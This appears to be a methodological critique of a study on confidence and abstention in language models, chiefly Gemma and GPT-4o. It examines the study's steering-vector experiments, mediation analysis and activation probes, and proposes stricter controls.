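Gemma's abstention rate may be 31.2%. The paper lists that figure as Gemma's error rate, but the reported 60.5% accuracy on answered questions is correct only if the error and abstention rates are swapped. The paper excludes a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on just 4% of questions.

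Using Phase 1 confidence to predict Phase 2 abstention is a good design because the model had no option to abstain in Phase 1. For GPT-4o, a rise of 0.1 in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, but confidence left much of the variation in abstention unexplained (pseudo-R² of 0.106). The prompt also warned that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some abstentions may therefore reflect a judgement that the right answer wasn't listed, which isn't quite the same as being unsure.

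In Phase 4, adding confidence to a regression on the threshold alone raised GPT-4o's pseudo-R² from 0.11 to 0.24. According to the fitted weights, GPT-4o was very cautious. At 80% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when told to answer if its confidence was above 46%. The researchers controlled the threshold but not the confidence, so Phase 4 provides causal evidence about the instruction but only correlational evidence about confidence. Gemma hardly abstained under the original wording, so the researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the 100% threshold. Gemma's Phase 4 results may therefore not carry over to ordinary prompts.

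### Steering Gemma towards and away from abstaining

The steering vector came from Phase 2 activations at the last prompt token, on questions outside the 500 used for testing. Kumaran and colleagues kept only trials that Gemma had answered correctly and ranked them by the margin

m = probability of the best answer option − probability of abstaining

They picked 25 of the top 75 trials and 25 of the bottom 75, balanced so that each option was chosen about as often in one group as in the other. Average confidence was 0.64 in the high group and 0.29 in the low group, and the abstention probability was 0.12 in the high group and 0.27 in the low group. The vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations. They scaled it to 3% of the residual stream's length, multiplied it by 0.5 to 2, and added or subtracted it at one layer at a time.

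Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Stronger pushes in either direction had larger effects. General damage to the network is unlikely to produce this pattern, so the results are convincing evidence that a direction in Gemma's middle layers influences whether it abstains.

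This result is weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence. The margin used to build the vector includes the probability of abstaining, so the algebra above also applies to abstention. The vector points from trials on which Gemma nearly chose option 5, the abstention option, to trials on which it didn't, so adding the vector should make abstention less likely whatever else it encodes. Abstention in this experiment was another token in the same softmax, so it is less separate from the output probabilities than a behaviour such as looking something up.

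The accuracy figures are another reason to doubt that steering lowered Gemma's confidence evenly across questions. Without steering, Gemma answered roughly 70% of questions and got about 60% of those right. Under the strongest steering towards low confidence, it answered only 33.5% and still got only 59.2% of those right. If steering had lowered confidence evenly, Gemma should have dropped its least confident answers first, and accuracy should have risen. We wouldn't expect a large rise, because Gemma's confidence is only a modest guide to its errors, but Gemma seems to have withheld right and wrong answers at about the same rate.

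### Pushes outside the normal range

A steering vector can put the residual stream in a state that no text would produce, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. The strongest push here was 6% of the residual stream's length, which can be large compared with how much activations naturally vary along the steering direction. For example, in a vector of length 100 with 5,000 equally variable entries, the typical component along any one direction is about 1.4, so a push of 6 would be more than four times that. A researcher can measure the natural variation by projecting ordinary activations onto the steering direction, then keep α inside the range that contains, say, 95% of the projected values.

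Kumaran and colleagues compare steering against no steering and against steering with the reversed vector. Adding random vectors of the same length would provide another check, by showing how much merely disturbing the network changes abstention. Purely random vectors are a weak control, because later layers may ignore most directions. A stricter control is to draw two groups of 25 trials at random from the same pool, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, rescale the result, and repeat this a hundred times. These vectors point in directions along which the activations do vary, but have no systematic link to the margin.

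### Reading the mediation analysis

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a treatment into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. If each unit of steering strength changes the intermediate variable by *a*, and each unit of that variable changes the log-odds of abstaining by *b*, the indirect effect is *a* × *b*. Kumaran and colleagues used two intermediate variables, the shift in the margin *m* relative to the unsteered run and what they call a policy shift, which is the change in the fitted curve that relates the best option's probability to the chance of abstaining.

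| Path from steering to abstention | Effect on log-odds per unit of strength | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Through the shift in the margin | −0.55 | 67.1% |
| Through the policy shift | −0.22 | 26.2% |
| Direct | −0.32 | 39% |
| Total, estimated separately | −0.82 | |

The direct share is −0.32/−0.82. The shares add up to about 132%, which the paper attributes to the nonlinear logistic model, so we shouldn't read 67.1% as two thirds of a whole. Controlling for question difficulty changed the 67.1% only slightly, to 71.0%.

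They conclude that steering works mainly by redistributing confidence and leaves the decision rule largely unchanged. The trouble is that the margin nearly defines the outcome. Gemma used greedy decoding, so among the five options it abstains exactly when option 5 has the highest probability, which is when m is negative. And by construction

steered margin = unsteered margin + shift in the margin

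Suppose the best answer has a probability of 0.30 and abstaining has 0.25. Steering changes these to 0.26 and 0.31, which shifts the margin by −0.10, from 0.05 to −0.05, so Gemma abstains. The unsteered margin and the shift together determine the choice, so any vector that affects abstention would show a strong path through the shift, even one that encoded only a preference for the token "5".

The analysis fits the policy-shift curve to the abstentions observed under steering, then uses that curve to explain the same abstentions. It also measures confidence only by the probability of the best real option. If steering moves probability from the second-best answer to option 5, abstention rises while the best option's probability stays the same, and the analysis counts this as a change of policy.

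A vector built from Phase 1 trials would provide a stronger test, because the model could not abstain in that phase. Kumaran and colleagues used Phase 2 trials because steering vectors usually come from the context in which researchers apply them. That is a fair reason, but the choice makes the result harder to interpret. Moving the abstention option to another number would help rule out a preference for "5", as would checking whether the same vector changes the model's stated confidence in an answer it has already given.

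### What the probes add

Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma's Phase 1 activations at the last prompt token. At layer 37, these probes explained less of the variance in stated confidence (R² = 0.39) than in rescaled confidence (R² = 0.58). Probes at the last token of the question, before the options appeared, explained none of the variance in either measure, so the signal doesn't come from the question's topic alone. R² for rescaled confidence kept rising to 0.74 at the final layer, as we'd expect, since the model computes that quantity from that layer. R² for stated confidence peaked between layers 37 and 40 and then declined.

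The two measures correlated at only 0.37 in Gemma. The activations explained much of the variation in each measure that the other did not, and adding the other measure to the activations explained little more. The paper infers that both measures are partial readouts of a richer internal representation of confidence. That may be true, but a vector with thousands of entries will usually contain more information than a single number, and the two probes could be using unrelated parts of it.

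Since the activations predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59), whatever the steering vector moves probably isn't detailed knowledge of which answers are wrong.

The activations predicted abstention much better. After controlling for both confidence measures, Phase 1 activations still predicted Phase 2 abstention with an AUROC of 0.77. Also controlling for the four option probabilities, the margin between the top two, and the entropy lowered this only to 0.75. Gemma's activations therefore contain a signal that influences or predicts abstention but that neither confidence measure captures. Kumaran and colleagues don't determine what it is. A vector that contrasts trials by how close the model came to abstaining could easily include this signal, which may therefore account for some of the steering effect.
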